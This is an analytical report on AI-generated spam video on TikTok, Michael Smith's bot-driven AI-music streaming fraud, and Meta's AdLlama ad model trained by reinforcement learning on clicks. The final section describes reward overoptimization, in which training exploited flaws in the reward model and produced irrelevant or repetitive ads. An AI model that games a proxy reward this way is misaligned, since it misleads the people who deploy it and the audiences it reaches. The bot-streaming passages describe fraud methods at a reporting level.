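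### How operators look for a hit

About two-thirds of the accounts stuck to a single subject and format, repeatedly posting slight variations on the same kind of video. Most of the videos on the ten most-viewed accounts seemed to come from one prompt or lightly edited versions of it. Another 19% of the accounts tried different formats, from cartoon animals to imitations of public figures. The earlier AI Forensics report uses 404 Media's term "brute force" for this approach, which resembles trying every combination on a lock.

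Operators also copied one another's successful formats, either by switching existing accounts to them or by opening new accounts just to exploit them. The researchers found 22 accounts that specialized in AI-generated scenes of young women in crowded subway cars. Many such accounts stopped posting once their trend had passed, leaving a page of almost identical clips.

Some operators could find trends to copy on a website called Yapper, whose landing page reads "Make Viral AI content". The bio of realscarytok, an account with more than half a million followers, linked to the site. Yapper offers a catalog of example videos, some with the view and like counts they got on social media. Each comes with a prompt that the site passes to a video model, so a customer can produce a variation without writing anything. The examples include fake videos of Donald Trump and one in which a Black man massages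 an elderly woman's neck and then throws her into a wall. The researchers matched posts from one monitored account to prompts in the catalog.

A catalog like this makes selection by people much easier, because the customer starts from videos that other people's audiences have already chosen. It also gives a misleading idea of the odds, because it shows the videos that got millions of views but not the failed videos made from the same prompts. Once thousands of customers have the same prompt, it loses its novelty, which may have been the reason it worked.

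### How often it works

Posting more did not bring many more views. Across the active accounts, the correlation between new posts and views was 0.20, which means that differences in posting can account for only 4% of the variation in views. No account was among both the ten most active and the ten most viewed. Veritaswebb's 374 posts averaged about 23,400 views, for a total of about 8.8 million, while lucyvision0, which posted sports and animal clips, got 98 million. Antonio.de.meo94 posted 167 videos that averaged 915 views.

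The weak correlation suggests that an operator's choice of format matters far more than how often they post, but it does not prove that bulk posting is pointless. If one video in a thousand goes viral, most people who post a hundred in a month will not have a viral video, and the best result rises only slowly with the number of attempts, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The month's views also include views of older videos. The account food.parody4 got 19.3 million views without a single video above 10,000, which makes sense only if that count covers only new videos and an older hit was still getting views.

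Posting correlated more strongly with gaining followers (0.57). Followers matter because TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays only accounts that have passed its thresholds for followers and recent views. As of autumn 2025, each video also had to be at least a minute long, be in 1080p and get at least 1,000 views. Of the 354 accounts, 129 had enough followers, 89 of those also had enough views, and 62 of those had posted at least one video longer than a minute. Only 13% of the accounts' videos were eligible for payment.

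Length was the main obstacle to getting paid. Most of the videos lasted five to eight seconds, about the most a video model would generate at once. Operators who wanted to be paid had to join at least six clips, and some took a shortcut. One video told a 35-second story in which children fall into a hole, disappear under cement and are rescued by a cat, then repeated it with different images. Video generators often return several videos for one prompt so that the customer can choose the best, and this operator apparently used two of them to get past a minute.

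Stanusch and colleagues estimated that 10,289 videos cost $8,100 to $25,800 to generate, or $0.79 to $2.51 per video. They multiplied the length of the videos by the prices of various video models, which ranged from $0.08 to $0.40 per second. By the same method, they estimated that operators spent between $1 and $1,237 per account. The estimates leave out clips that operators generated and discarded, which would raise them, and free offers from companies trying to attract users, which would lower them.

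At those prices, antonio.de.meo94's 167 videos would have cost between about $130 and $420. They got about 153,000 views, which would have been worth about $153 at a hypothetical $1 per 1,000 views if TikTok had paid for all of them. At the same rate, lucyvision0's views for the month would have been worth $98,000. These are not estimates of what either account earned, but they show why the business can attract newcomers even if most lose money.

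Some operators looked for other income. The researchers found 12 accounts that posted advertisements or sponsored videos (a misplaced footnote number makes this look like 125 in their report). Two of them promoted health supplements. Both had built an audience with other material, switched to health advice, and then started selling. Their engagement fell steeply once they did. Other accounts featured an AI-generated influencer who spoke in the first person and took on brand partnerships, some of them undisclosed. Two accounts sold their own merchandise.

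Like the Facebook teachers, 38 accounts offered help to beginners, using their bios to advertise AI video tools or paid courses on making viral content. This was more common than selling supplements.

Accounts can also make money through TikTok Shop, which lets users sell products inside the app. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found 11 accounts with active shop listings that had posted racist AI-generated videos in the previous five months. One of them posted a clip of soldiers on a beach firing at a dinghy, which got almost half a million views. The same user sold iPhone accessories and walkie-talkies, and would have received a cut of each sale, usually up to 20%. An account like this can make money from hatred of migrants without one-minute videos or 10,000 followers, as long as its videos bring people to the shop.

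### What the accounts posted

Nearly a third of the accounts in the AI Forensics study posted content that sexualized women's bodies. Some specialized in AI-generated girls who looked underage, although TikTok bans realistic AI images of people under 18. In the subway trend, some scenes amounted to sexual assault, and 17 accounts specialized in suggestive scenes between a mother and her young son. TikTok did recommend these accounts, although their number partly reflects how the feed drifted.

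Other accounts posted fake news. Realscarytok's operator made videos that looked like television reports, some with the ABC News logo. Another account, nocturnal_ai, mixed anti-immigrant scenes of a ruined future with posts for and against candidates in Poland's 2025 election. Eight accounts specialized in a trend that began as satire about Israel's territorial claims and soon turned to antisemitic stereotypes.

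TikTok often acted slowly or not at all. Realscarytok had 85 million views across 1,333 videos by September 13, and it and nocturnal_ai stayed up until October 17. By mid-November, 68 of the 383 accounts (18%) were gone. Outsiders cannot tell whether TikTok removed an account or its owner deleted it. Some owners came back under new names with the same videos.

None of the ten most-viewed accounts focused on women's bodies. They mostly showed toddlers, animals and cartoons, while two told clickbait stories. Five of the ten most active accounts posted sexualized content, but three of those five averaged fewer than 8,000 views per post.

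The fake news and hate accounts did not do especially well either. Realscarytok averaged about 64,000 views per video, nocturnal_ai about 77,000, and an account from the antisemitic trend about 65,000. The average for all posts in the study was about 103,000, though a few very popular videos probably raise that figure. So the data do not show that TikTok's audience reliably rewards the most hateful or sexualized material. They fit better with operators trying many kinds of material, including some that TikTok forbids, and the cat content drawing the largest audiences.

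Content can still do harm without reaching the top ten. An account that posted images of young girls got more than 10,000 views on nearly every video, which suggests that the recommender was consistently showing them to people likely to watch. A false disaster report with 60,000 views can also do more damage than a cat video with 60 million.

Extremist messages can also spread through harmless formats. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes users who took up a viral trend for AI-generated talking fruit and vegetables. They made a "Carrot Khalifah" who promises his army that the Carrot State will rise again, an allusion to an Islamic State slogan, and added hashtags that the group's supporters use on TikTok. Some of this may be a joke in poor taste, but propagandists can copy a popular format as easily as spammers can.

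According to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*, The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts in 2026 whose AI-generated influencers praised Trump and attacked the left. Some of the accounts had more than 35,000 followers. Their operators may have wanted votes, money or both, and view counts can't show which.

### How much of TikTok is AI-generated

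AI Forensics' first study used search results to avoid the effects of a personalized feed. In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues looked at the top 30 TikTok results for 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter contained AI-generated imagery, and more than 80% of that material came from agentic AI accounts. Instagram's results contained much less, only 13 posts in all.

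Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* used data from May 2026 and produced a much higher headline figure. The company repeated its YouTube test with a new TikTok account and classified 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as AI slop, compared with 21% on YouTube. (One of the report's own headings says "One in Three", which contradicts this.)

Kapwing's staff also checked 10,742 videos featured on the pages of popular hashtags in 20 categories. The share of slop varied enormously:

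| Category | Share classified as AI slop |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

The pattern is plausible because fitness and fashion videos usually depend on a particular person's body or face, while a video about the Roman Empire needs images of things nobody can film. The figures for health and history are also fairly close to what AI Forensics found in search results a year earlier.

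The 59% figure is much less reliable. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* points out that it comes from a single account. The test may also have influenced the result. AI Forensics filled a feed with AI videos by watching them to the end, and a reviewer who keeps watching a strange clip to decide whether it is AI-generated sends TikTok the same signal. Kapwing does not say how long its staff watched each video. If they spent longer on the doubtful ones, the feed would have shifted toward AI videos well before the 500th video.

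Another weakness is that Kapwing's count doesn't match its definition of slop. Kapwing describes slop as careless and low-quality, but counted every video with obvious AI-generated visuals, along with low-quality compilations that had AI-written scripts and voices. The count would therefore include a carefully made AI animation about cells but miss a careless video with convincing AI images. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* calls the method transparent but subjective, and notes that Kapwing sells video-editing tools and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

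Kapwing says in its introduction that 57.4% of TikTok videos aimed at children are slop, but its staff looked at 2,000 videos featured on hashtag pages, not at any child's feed. On the page for #cartoonkids, 97 of 100 videos were slop. Spammers attach popular hashtags to everything they post, so those pages may contain far more AI content than children see.

### Labels

TikTok requires users to label realistic AI-generated content. They can switch on an official label or mention AI in the description or hashtags, and TikTok can also add a label when it detects AI. Stanusch and colleagues checked 25,150 posts from the monitored accounts. Creators had used the official label on 30% and mentioned AI in the description of another 12%. TikTok had labeled 1.38%. About 55% had no label of any kind.

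The 55% is probably close to the rate of rule-breaking, though not the same as it. TikTok does not require labels on unrealistic AI content, such as a cartoon cat, but more than 80% of the AI content in AI Forensics' earlier study was photorealistic. The 1.38% slightly understates TikTok's detection, because TikTok had no need to label posts that their creators had already labeled. Of the 14,574 posts whose creators disclosed nothing, TikTok labeled 347, or 2.4%. That is still very low, especially for accounts that posted almost only AI videos, where one check of the whole account could have identified thousands of them.

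Most operators do not seem to have been hiding their use of AI, although only 38 always labeled their posts, 229 sometimes did, and 112 never did. When they mentioned AI in the description, 85% did so within the first 80 characters, which users can see without opening the full text. Some removed an AI hashtag for a day and then put it back, perhaps to see whether it affected their view counts.

Labeling probably made little difference to a video's reach. The researchers found no relevant correlation between the two. This is the best available evidence on whether spammers lose much by labeling their videos honestly, a question that Meta's new labeling rules raise. The finding is only a correlational one, and creators may label some kinds of video more than others, but it suggests that a label alone will not put many of these accounts out of business.

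Viewers did not often question whether the videos were real. The researchers searched the first 50 comments under each post for phrases such as "is this real". Of the posts with comments, 16.5% had at least one that mentioned AI or doubted the video. Political videos and fake news attracted the most doubt.

### TikTok's controls

In November 2025, shortly before AI Forensics published its study, TikTok announced a setting that lets users see more or less AI-generated content in their feeds (TikTok, *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content*, 2025). The setting cannot remove AI content completely, and TikTok (2026) still described it as a test in March. It also depends on TikTok knowing which videos are AI-generated, so a user who chooses to see less may mainly lose videos from creators who label their work and continue to see unlabeled ones.

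TikTok has tried to improve its detection of AI-generated videos. It reads Content Credentials, data that some AI tools attach to a file to record how it was made, but these can disappear when someone edits the video or uploads it again. TikTok therefore began adding invisible watermarks to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials. The number of videos it has labeled rose from 1.3 billion in November 2025 to more than 3 billion by July 2026, an average increase of about seven million a day. The rise could come from better labeling, more AI videos or both, and TikTok does not publish the figures needed to tell.

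The change most relevant to bulk posting came in July 2026, when TikTok said it would start testing better detection of whole accounts dedicated to AI-generated spam, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (2026). Judging whole accounts makes sense because spam is easier to recognize from 200 nearly identical cat videos than from one. But the tests cover only politics and current events, financial advice and medicine, and TikTok did not say what would happen to an account it caught. TechRadar's *TikTok says AI-generated spam ‘crowds out original creators’* quotes the company's complaint about such accounts. The videos of toddlers and animals that got the most views in 2025 also crowd out creators, but they fall outside all three subjects.

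In November 2026, TikTok also released a public tool for checking whether an image or video came from TikTok's own AI features, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*. The tool therefore offers little help with clips from the Google, OpenAI or Chinese models that AI Forensics priced.

### What European law requires

Two European Union laws are relevant to these labels. One, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms, including TikTok, to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. Under Article 35(1)(k), the measures they may take, where applicable, include prominently marking generated or manipulated media that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. TikTok therefore does not automatically break the law by missing a label, but a regulator could treat thousands of missing labels as evidence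 that its measures are inadequate.

The AI Act mainly applies to the people and companies that make or use AI systems. As AI Forensics' first report explains, its transparency duties in Article 50 do not bind platforms that only distribute AI-generated content. Two of the duties matter here:

- *Labeling deepfakes.* Since August 2, 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.
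- *Marking output.* Companies that provide generators must mark what they produce in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this has applied since August 2, 2026 to generators released on or after that date, and since December 2 to older ones.

The extra four months for older generators came from the AI Omnibus, an amending law that also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. It did not postpone the duty to label deepfakes, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. FEDIL's *AI Act update* puts the maximum fine for breaking either duty at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It adds that content published before the rules applied needs no label.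 The posts that AI Forensics collected in 2025 therefore don't need labels. In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that explains how to comply.

The deepfake duty would cover a news report with a fake ABC News logo, but not a talking carrot, because a deepfake has to look authentic. The duty would also be hard to enforce against an anonymous operator who can delete an account and return the next week under another name.

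The marking duty looks more promising. It applies to the companies behind the generators, which are far fewer and easier to find than account operators. If Google's or Alibaba's model marks every clip, and the mark survives editing and uploading, TikTok can label the video even if the operator is careless or dishonest. The act does not require TikTok to look for the marks, but the company already reads Content Credentials and has reason to read similar marks. The duty did not apply to older generators until December 2, 2026, so it is too early to see any result in TikTok's labels.

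## AI-generated music and faked listening on streaming services

Music streaming services pay according to how often a song is played, and software can play a song as easily as a person can. TikTok's bulk posters still needed people to watch their automated videos, but an operator who automates both the songs and the listening can earn money without a human audience. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, did this for years and took in more than $8 million.

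### The Michael Smith case

The fullest account of the scheme is the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), an indictment that quotes many of his emails. Smith has since pleaded guilty to one of its three counts.

He started in 2017, before he had any AI music. He bought email addresses in bulk, registered accounts under invented names, and paid people in the United States and abroad to enter the data. He mostly bought family plans, which cost less per user. A Manhattan company issued debit cards for what he claimed were his employees. The accounts ran in browser tabs on rented cloud computers, where small programs played his songs continuously.

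In October 2017, Smith emailed himself a calculation. He had 52 cloud accounts with 20 bots (automated listeners) on each, and each bot could play about 636 songs a day, or one every 2 minutes and 16 seconds around the clock. He assumed a royalty of half a cent per stream:

52 × 20 × 636 = 661,440 streams a day

661,440 × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year

The operation later grew to as many as 10,000 active accounts at times. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) gives prosecutors' figures for April 2023, when Smith's tracks got 80.9 million streams from YouTube Music family plans alone, or about 2.7 million a day. Taylor Swift's entire catalog got 9.3 million from the same plans. This comparison overstates Smith's streams relative to Swift's, since he favored family plans and her fans also use other kinds of account.

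The more bots Smith used, the more songs he needed. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in 2019. His own catalog was small, so he tried using a music publicist's catalog, then selling fake streams to other musicians, but neither gave him enough material. In 2018 he began working with the chief executive of an AI music company and a promoter. Under a contract signed in February 2019, the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month in return for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. The executive described the product to him as "instant music". The files arrived with random characters as names, so Smith generated song titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calm Baseball".

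A billion streams spread over tens of thousands of songs would come to tens of thousands of plays per song, not the couple that prosecutors wrote. Smith's own totals better show how thinly he spread his streams. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents per stream. If he used 300,000 songs (the indictment gives only "hundreds of thousands"), each got about seven plays a day across all the services, which looks like the audience of an obscure musician with a few loyal fans.

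The Facebook and TikTok operators posted in bulk because they hoped for a hit. Smith, by contrast, had no reason to find out which songs people liked, because a hit would have put him at risk. Quality mattered only because it helped him avoid detection. In 2020, the AI executive told him that the songs were now 10 to 20 times better and could have vocals. According to prosecutors, this made the services less likely to notice the faked listening.

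Several companies noticed anyway. In March 2018 a distributor, one of the firms that place independent music on streaming services, told Smith that one of his songs fit the pattern of streaming abuse. That October it said it planned to remove all his releases. In 2019 a streaming service concluded that he had faked streams, and he demanded that it reinstate his music and pay the money it had withheld. He denied the accusations and carried on, using at least three distributors over time. In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that pays songwriters for US streams, halted his payments, and his representatives told it that his works were "human-authored".

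Prosecutors charged him in September 2024. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on March 19, 2026, and was sentenced to 18 months in prison on October 6, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He must also forfeit $8,091,843.64 and serve two years of supervised release, according to Stereogum's *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (2026). Denmark had already prosecuted someone for streaming fraud, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026), so Stereogum's headline is wrong to call this the first case. Cooke also reports that US prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years.

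### Who loses the money

Smith's lawyers told the court that his scheme had not seriously hurt any one musician, and called the losses "a drop in an ocean". Whether they are right depends on how streaming royalties work.

A streaming service generally doesn't pay a fixed price per stream. It sets aside a percentage of its revenue, with separate pools for recordings and for songwriting, and each pool is shared out in proportion to streams:

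payment = pool × (artist's streams / all streams)

Suppose 1,000 subscribers each contribute $1 to the pool and play 100 songs. The resulting 100,000 streams are worth one cent each. A fraudster then opens ten accounts, which add $10 to the pool, and has them play his own songs 25,000 times in total. The pool is now $1,010 and there are 125,000 streams, so each stream is worth about 0.8 cents.

| | Streams | Payment before the fraud | Payment after |
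|---|---|---|---|
| One singer | 10,000 | $100 | $80.80 |
| All other real artists | 90,000 | $900 | $727.20 |
| Fraudster | 25,000 | $0 | $202 |

The singer loses 19% of her income even though her fans played her songs as often as before. No listener heard a fake song or paid more, so none has reason to complain. The service pays out the same share of its revenue either way, and it gained ten subscriptions. It therefore has less reason to look for fraud than a shop has to look for thieves, though record labels can pressure it.

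Smith could afford to pay a subscription fee for each bot because, by his 2017 calculation, each one earned him about $95 a month.

His lawyers may have been right that each musician lost little. If 100,000 musicians had shared a loss of $8.09 million equally, each would have lost about $81 over seven years. But spreading the loss did not reduce the total, and the small individual amounts kept the victims from noticing. The judge, John Koeltl, answered the lawyers' argument with "The victims are the artists," according to Novaknown.

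### What Deezer has found

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes the most detailed figures on AI music. It receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days, these tracks make up more than half of all new music delivered to the service. But they account for only 1 to 3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025.

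If 85% of streams of AI tracks on Deezer are fraudulent, real people's listening to these tracks makes up 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams on the service. This estimate is rough because the two figures behind it may cover different periods, and "up to" 85% means the fraudulent share could be lower. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which partly explains the low listening. A service that recommended them might see much more.

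The number of AI-generated tracks is growing quickly. Deezer identified more than 13.4 million in 2025, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, and 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. That leaves nearly 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, although 90,000 a day would add up to only about 22 million. Perhaps Deezer also found AI tracks among older uploads.

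Deezer's figures don't quite show that people upload these tracks mainly to commit fraud, though the company says this is evident. If 85% of the streams are fake, a few operations with many bots could be responsible for nearly all of them, while most uploaders are hobbyists whose songs get few plays. Deezer has not published the share of uploaders who cheat, which would settle the question.

Deezer's software detects AI tracks by looking for signatures that distinguish synthetic audio from authentic recordings. It can recognize the output of the most popular generators, such as Suno and Udio, and the company can add others if it has examples of their output. Deezer says the software is also getting better at recognizing generators it has no examples from. In July, RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) relayed the company's claim that it filters out 99.9% of AI-made music.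 A company can measure that rate on test songs whose origin it knows, but it can't count the AI songs it has missed on its service. Human-made tracks that are wrongly flagged lose their place in recommendations. If Deezer receives about 90,000 human-made tracks a day, an error rate of one in a thousand would affect 90 of them. Deezer's accuracy claims call for some caution because it also licenses the software to other companies.

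### AI acts that people listen to

Some AI music does have an audience. The best-known example is The Velvet Sundown, a soft-rock act that appeared on Spotify in June 2025 and passed a million monthly listeners within weeks. Its profile described it as a four-piece band until July, when the description changed to a "synthetic music project" under human creative direction.

There is a good case for treating an act like the Velvet Sundown differently from Smith's operation. When a person plays one of its songs to the end, the stream is at least weak evidence that somebody wanted to hear it, which a bot's stream is not. Smith's offense also did not depend on AI. He lied about who was listening, and he was already doing so in 2017 with music made by people. Taking royalties away from every AI track would punish people for using AI rather than for faking streams.

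Even if The Velvet Sundown's listeners were real, they were arguably misled, and many people seem to mind this. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 72% of streaming users in a November survey of 9,000 people in eight countries wanted to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music. Labeling the music as AI-generated would solve that problem without changing anyone's payments. A successful AI act also takes a share of the royalty pool from human musicians, as a successful new human band does. Whether this displacement is acceptable is a separate question from whether it is fraud.

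Spotify's monthly listener count includes anyone who played an artist's song at least once in the past 28 days, even someone who left a playlist on while cooking. An artist with a million monthly listeners therefore doesn't necessarily have a million fans.

Deezer has better evidence that ordinary people come across AI music. Of more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Some were certainly mistaken, but the two numbers don't show how many because they come from different groups of people. The 57% is compatible with AI music's tiny share of real listening because playlists are large. Somebody with 1,000 saved songs, three of them AI-generated, counts toward the 57% even though AI made only 0.3% of their collection.

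People are also bad at recognizing these songs. In a blind test for the 2025 edition of the survey, 97% of participants failed to tell two AI songs from one human one. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, flipping a coin for each song would give a 12.5% pass rate. Only 3% passed, so something about those particular songs probably misled participants. Three songs are too few to show how well people recognize AI music in general.

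### Changing who gets paid

The most direct countermeasure is not to pay for fake streams. Deezer excludes streams it judges manipulated from its royalty calculations, whether AI or a person made the song. In the example above, this would restore the singer's income almost exactly. But the service has to recognize fake listening first, and Smith put most of his effort into making his bots hard to recognize.

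Since 2024, Spotify has also required a track to have at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties. The track also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret so that fraudsters can't aim for it. These rules make it harder to profit from spreading fake streams thinly across many songs. Smith's 300,000 songs averaged about 2,600 streams a year each. If divided evenly among the four services that prosecutors name, that is about 650 on each, too few to earn anything under Spotify's rule. But he could have used fewer songs, since even a song with 1,100 plays a year gets about three a day, which still looks unremarkable. A real musician's track with 900 plays also earns nothing under the rule, though at 0.3 cents each those plays would have been worth only $2.70.

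Spotify also charges labels and distributors for tracks with flagrant artificial streaming, which gives distributors a reason to drop a client like Smith instead of accepting his denials. However, an innocent musician may have to pay for someone else's bots. Smith falsely blamed promotion companies for his suspicious numbers, but the same explanation could be true for a musician who hired a dishonest promoter.

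A more thorough change would divide each subscriber's money only among the artists that subscriber played. The fraudster's ten accounts in the example could then earn back no more than the $10 they put in, and extra plays would gain him nothing. He could still profit by taking over real people's accounts.

### Limiting or labeling AI music

Other measures target the songs themselves. Spotify announced in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months. Its definition of spam also covers duplicates and very short tracks made to collect royalties, so the figure is not a count of AI songs. In the same announcement, Spotify banned unauthorized imitations of an artist's voice and backed a standard for crediting the use of AI, which relies on musicians and their distributors to disclose that use.

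In July 2026, Deezer said it would delete AI tracks linked to fake plays and any that nobody had played for six months. The second rule removes abandoned songs, but a fraudster can keep a song online by having a bot play it twice a year.

Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations in the hope of preventing AI music from taking much of the royalty pool, but this doesn't change how it pays for them. The measure should work against operators who need recommendations to find listeners, as the TikTok accounts did. It doesn't stop bots, which play the tracks they are programmed to play. It therefore mostly affects acts like The Velvet Sundown, which have a better claim to royalties than bot operators do.

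The same is true of labels, and of a filter that Deezer plans to introduce before the end of 2026 to let users remove AI music from their search results. Wendel reports that 41% of streaming users want such a filter. It will help them avoid songs they don't want, but it wouldn't have stopped Smith, whose bots would have left it off. AI detection can still help with fraud, because when an account uploads 10,000 generated songs in a month, investigators have reason to check who is playing them. It would have missed the first year of Smith's scheme, though, when the bots were playing music made by people.

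## Language models trained on clicks and user ratings

In the cases so far, people or programs used engagement numbers to choose among a generator's outputs. Meta has also used them to train the generator itself. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* how the company trained a language model called AdLlama to write ads that more people click on, then tested it on tens of thousands of advertisers. Few companies have described this kind of training in as much detail.

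AdLlama works inside Text Generation, a feature of the software that businesses use to buy ads on Facebook. A bookseller might type "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today." The model suggests other versions, which the bookseller can use, edit or ignore. The bookseller can run up to five versions at once, and Meta's delivery system favors the ones that perform best.

When Meta launched the feature in November 2023, the model behind it had only learned to imitate examples of good advertising copy. Engineers had trained a small version of Llama 2 Chat, one of Meta's openly released models, on ads that a larger model had rewritten following instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question". An improved version also learned from rewrites by human contractors. AdLlama is that improved version with further training on clicks, which neither earlier version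 had used.

### Turning clicks into a score

An ad's click-through rate depends on much more than its wording, since people respond differently to a restaurant's ad and a real estate agent's. Meta already had data that controlled for these other factors. Before Text Generation existed, advertisers could write several versions of an ad's text themselves and have Meta test them. The versions differed only in body text, with the same picture, title and targeting.

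Jiang and colleagues took English ad texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times. They paired versions of the same ad and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. This gave them about 7 million pairs of human-written texts.

They used the pairs to train a reward model, which reads an ad text and gives it a score, *r*. The scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into ratings:

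probability that text A beats text B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r* of A − *r* of B))

If the two scores are equal, the probability that A wins is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the texts that won get high probabilities. The researchers also tried predicting each ad's CTR directly, but that model was worse at the task they needed, ranking similar texts.

On pairs it had not seen before, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is a weak result, partly because chance has a large effect on the data. Suppose people click on one text 3.1% of the time and on another 3.3% of the time. After 2,000 showings each, the expected totals are about 62 and 66 clicks, and chance alone will put the worse text ahead about a third of the time. Even a model that always picked the better text would therefore get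 many such pairs wrong.

The two texts may also have reached different people. The older feature both tested the versions and optimized which ones Facebook showed, so one text may have reached more people who were likely to click on anything. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in CTR to the text, though they describe CTR as reflecting both the delivery system and the users. Some of what the reward model learned may therefore come from differences in audience rather than in writing.

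### Training the model to raise the score

The next step was reinforcement learning. AdLlama wrote a version of an ad, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted AdLlama's parameters to make high-scoring texts more likely. No Facebook user saw these drafts, because the reward model stood in for the audience. The training tried to maximize the average of

*r* − β × KL − α × length

Each term has a separate job:

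- *r*, the predicted reward, pushes the model toward texts that should get more clicks.
- KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's writing has drifted from that of the original model. If AdLlama becomes ten times as likely as the original to write a certain text, that text contributes log 10, or about 2.3. The penalty discourages strange texts that happen to get high scores, which is the danger in extremal Goodhart.
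- *Length* counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text. Without this penalty, the model tended to write ads that were too long.

The numbers β and α set how much each penalty matters. In theory, the model that maximizes this objective multiplies the original probability of each text by e^((*r* − α × length) / β). Suppose the original model was equally likely to write two texts of the same length, and one scores 0.28 higher, which corresponds to a 57% chance of winning. If β is 1, training makes the higher-scoring text 1.3 times as likely as the other. If β is 0.1, it becomes about 16 times as likely. Jiang and colleagues do not give their value of β, and in practice training stops well before this ideal. But a generator can still acquire a strong habit from a reward model's slight preference, including a mistaken one.

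The penalties did not fully solve the problem. The reward model's scores kept rising, but after a certain number of training steps the ads began to get irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers blame overoptimization, in which training exploits the reward model's imperfections. This is an example of Goodhart's law that engineers can observe during training.

They responded by choosing carefully which saved version of the model to use, checking the scores against another reward model trained on different data and having people compare a small number of texts. The extra reward model could catch errors peculiar to the first one, but it had also been trained on clicks, so it could not catch texts that got clicks for bad reasons. The human comparisons might have caught those texts, although repetitive writing is much easier to notice than a slightly exaggerated promise.

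### The test on advertisers

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or the imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher CTR, an increase from about 3.1% to 3.3%. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296).

The effect is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13%. The 6.7% figure is adjusted for differences between advertisers, such as their earlier click-through rates. The unadjusted rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of 13%, so the researchers used the smaller number as their headline.

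The test compared two AI models, so it doesn't show that AI writes better ads than people. It may also understate how much the training improved the texts. The CTR covers all the ads aimed at an immediate response that each advertiser created during the ten weeks, with or without AI text. Only about 26% of the advertisers had created an ad with AI text in the three months before the test. If many advertisers still weren't using the feature during the test, the effect on those who were must have been larger than 6.7%.

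Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8, while the number of ads stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that advertisers liked its suggestions better. But the extra variations make the main result harder to interpret, because they give Meta's delivery system more versions of each ad to choose from. The CTR would tend to rise even if the extra versions were no better than the others on average. Some of the 6.7% increase may therefore come from this selection rather than better writing.

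### What the test did not measure

The researchers write that click-through rate is usually a proxy for the conversion rate, the number of purchases or other desired actions per showing. They used clicks because purchases are too rare. If one click in 20 leads to a sale, a text that Facebook shows 2,000 times will produce about three sales, too few to tell whether it is better than another text.

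They nevertheless describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That is true only if the extra people who clicked were about as likely to buy something as the others. With a 6.7% higher CTR, sales would fall if the share of clicks leading to a purchase dropped by more than about 6%. A teasing text could easily cause such a drop by attracting people who wouldn't have clicked if they had known what was on sale.

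Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a test of whether AdLlama's ads were accurate or how they affected the people who saw them. The appendix does note, in discussing how the imitation models were trained, that ads rewritten by the larger AI model contained more hallucinations (made-up information) than those rewritten by people, so Meta knew that fabrication was a problem in some of the material AdLlama's predecessor had learned from. The paper's limitations section mentions creativity, tone and the variety of ads on the platform, but it doesn't mention accuracy.

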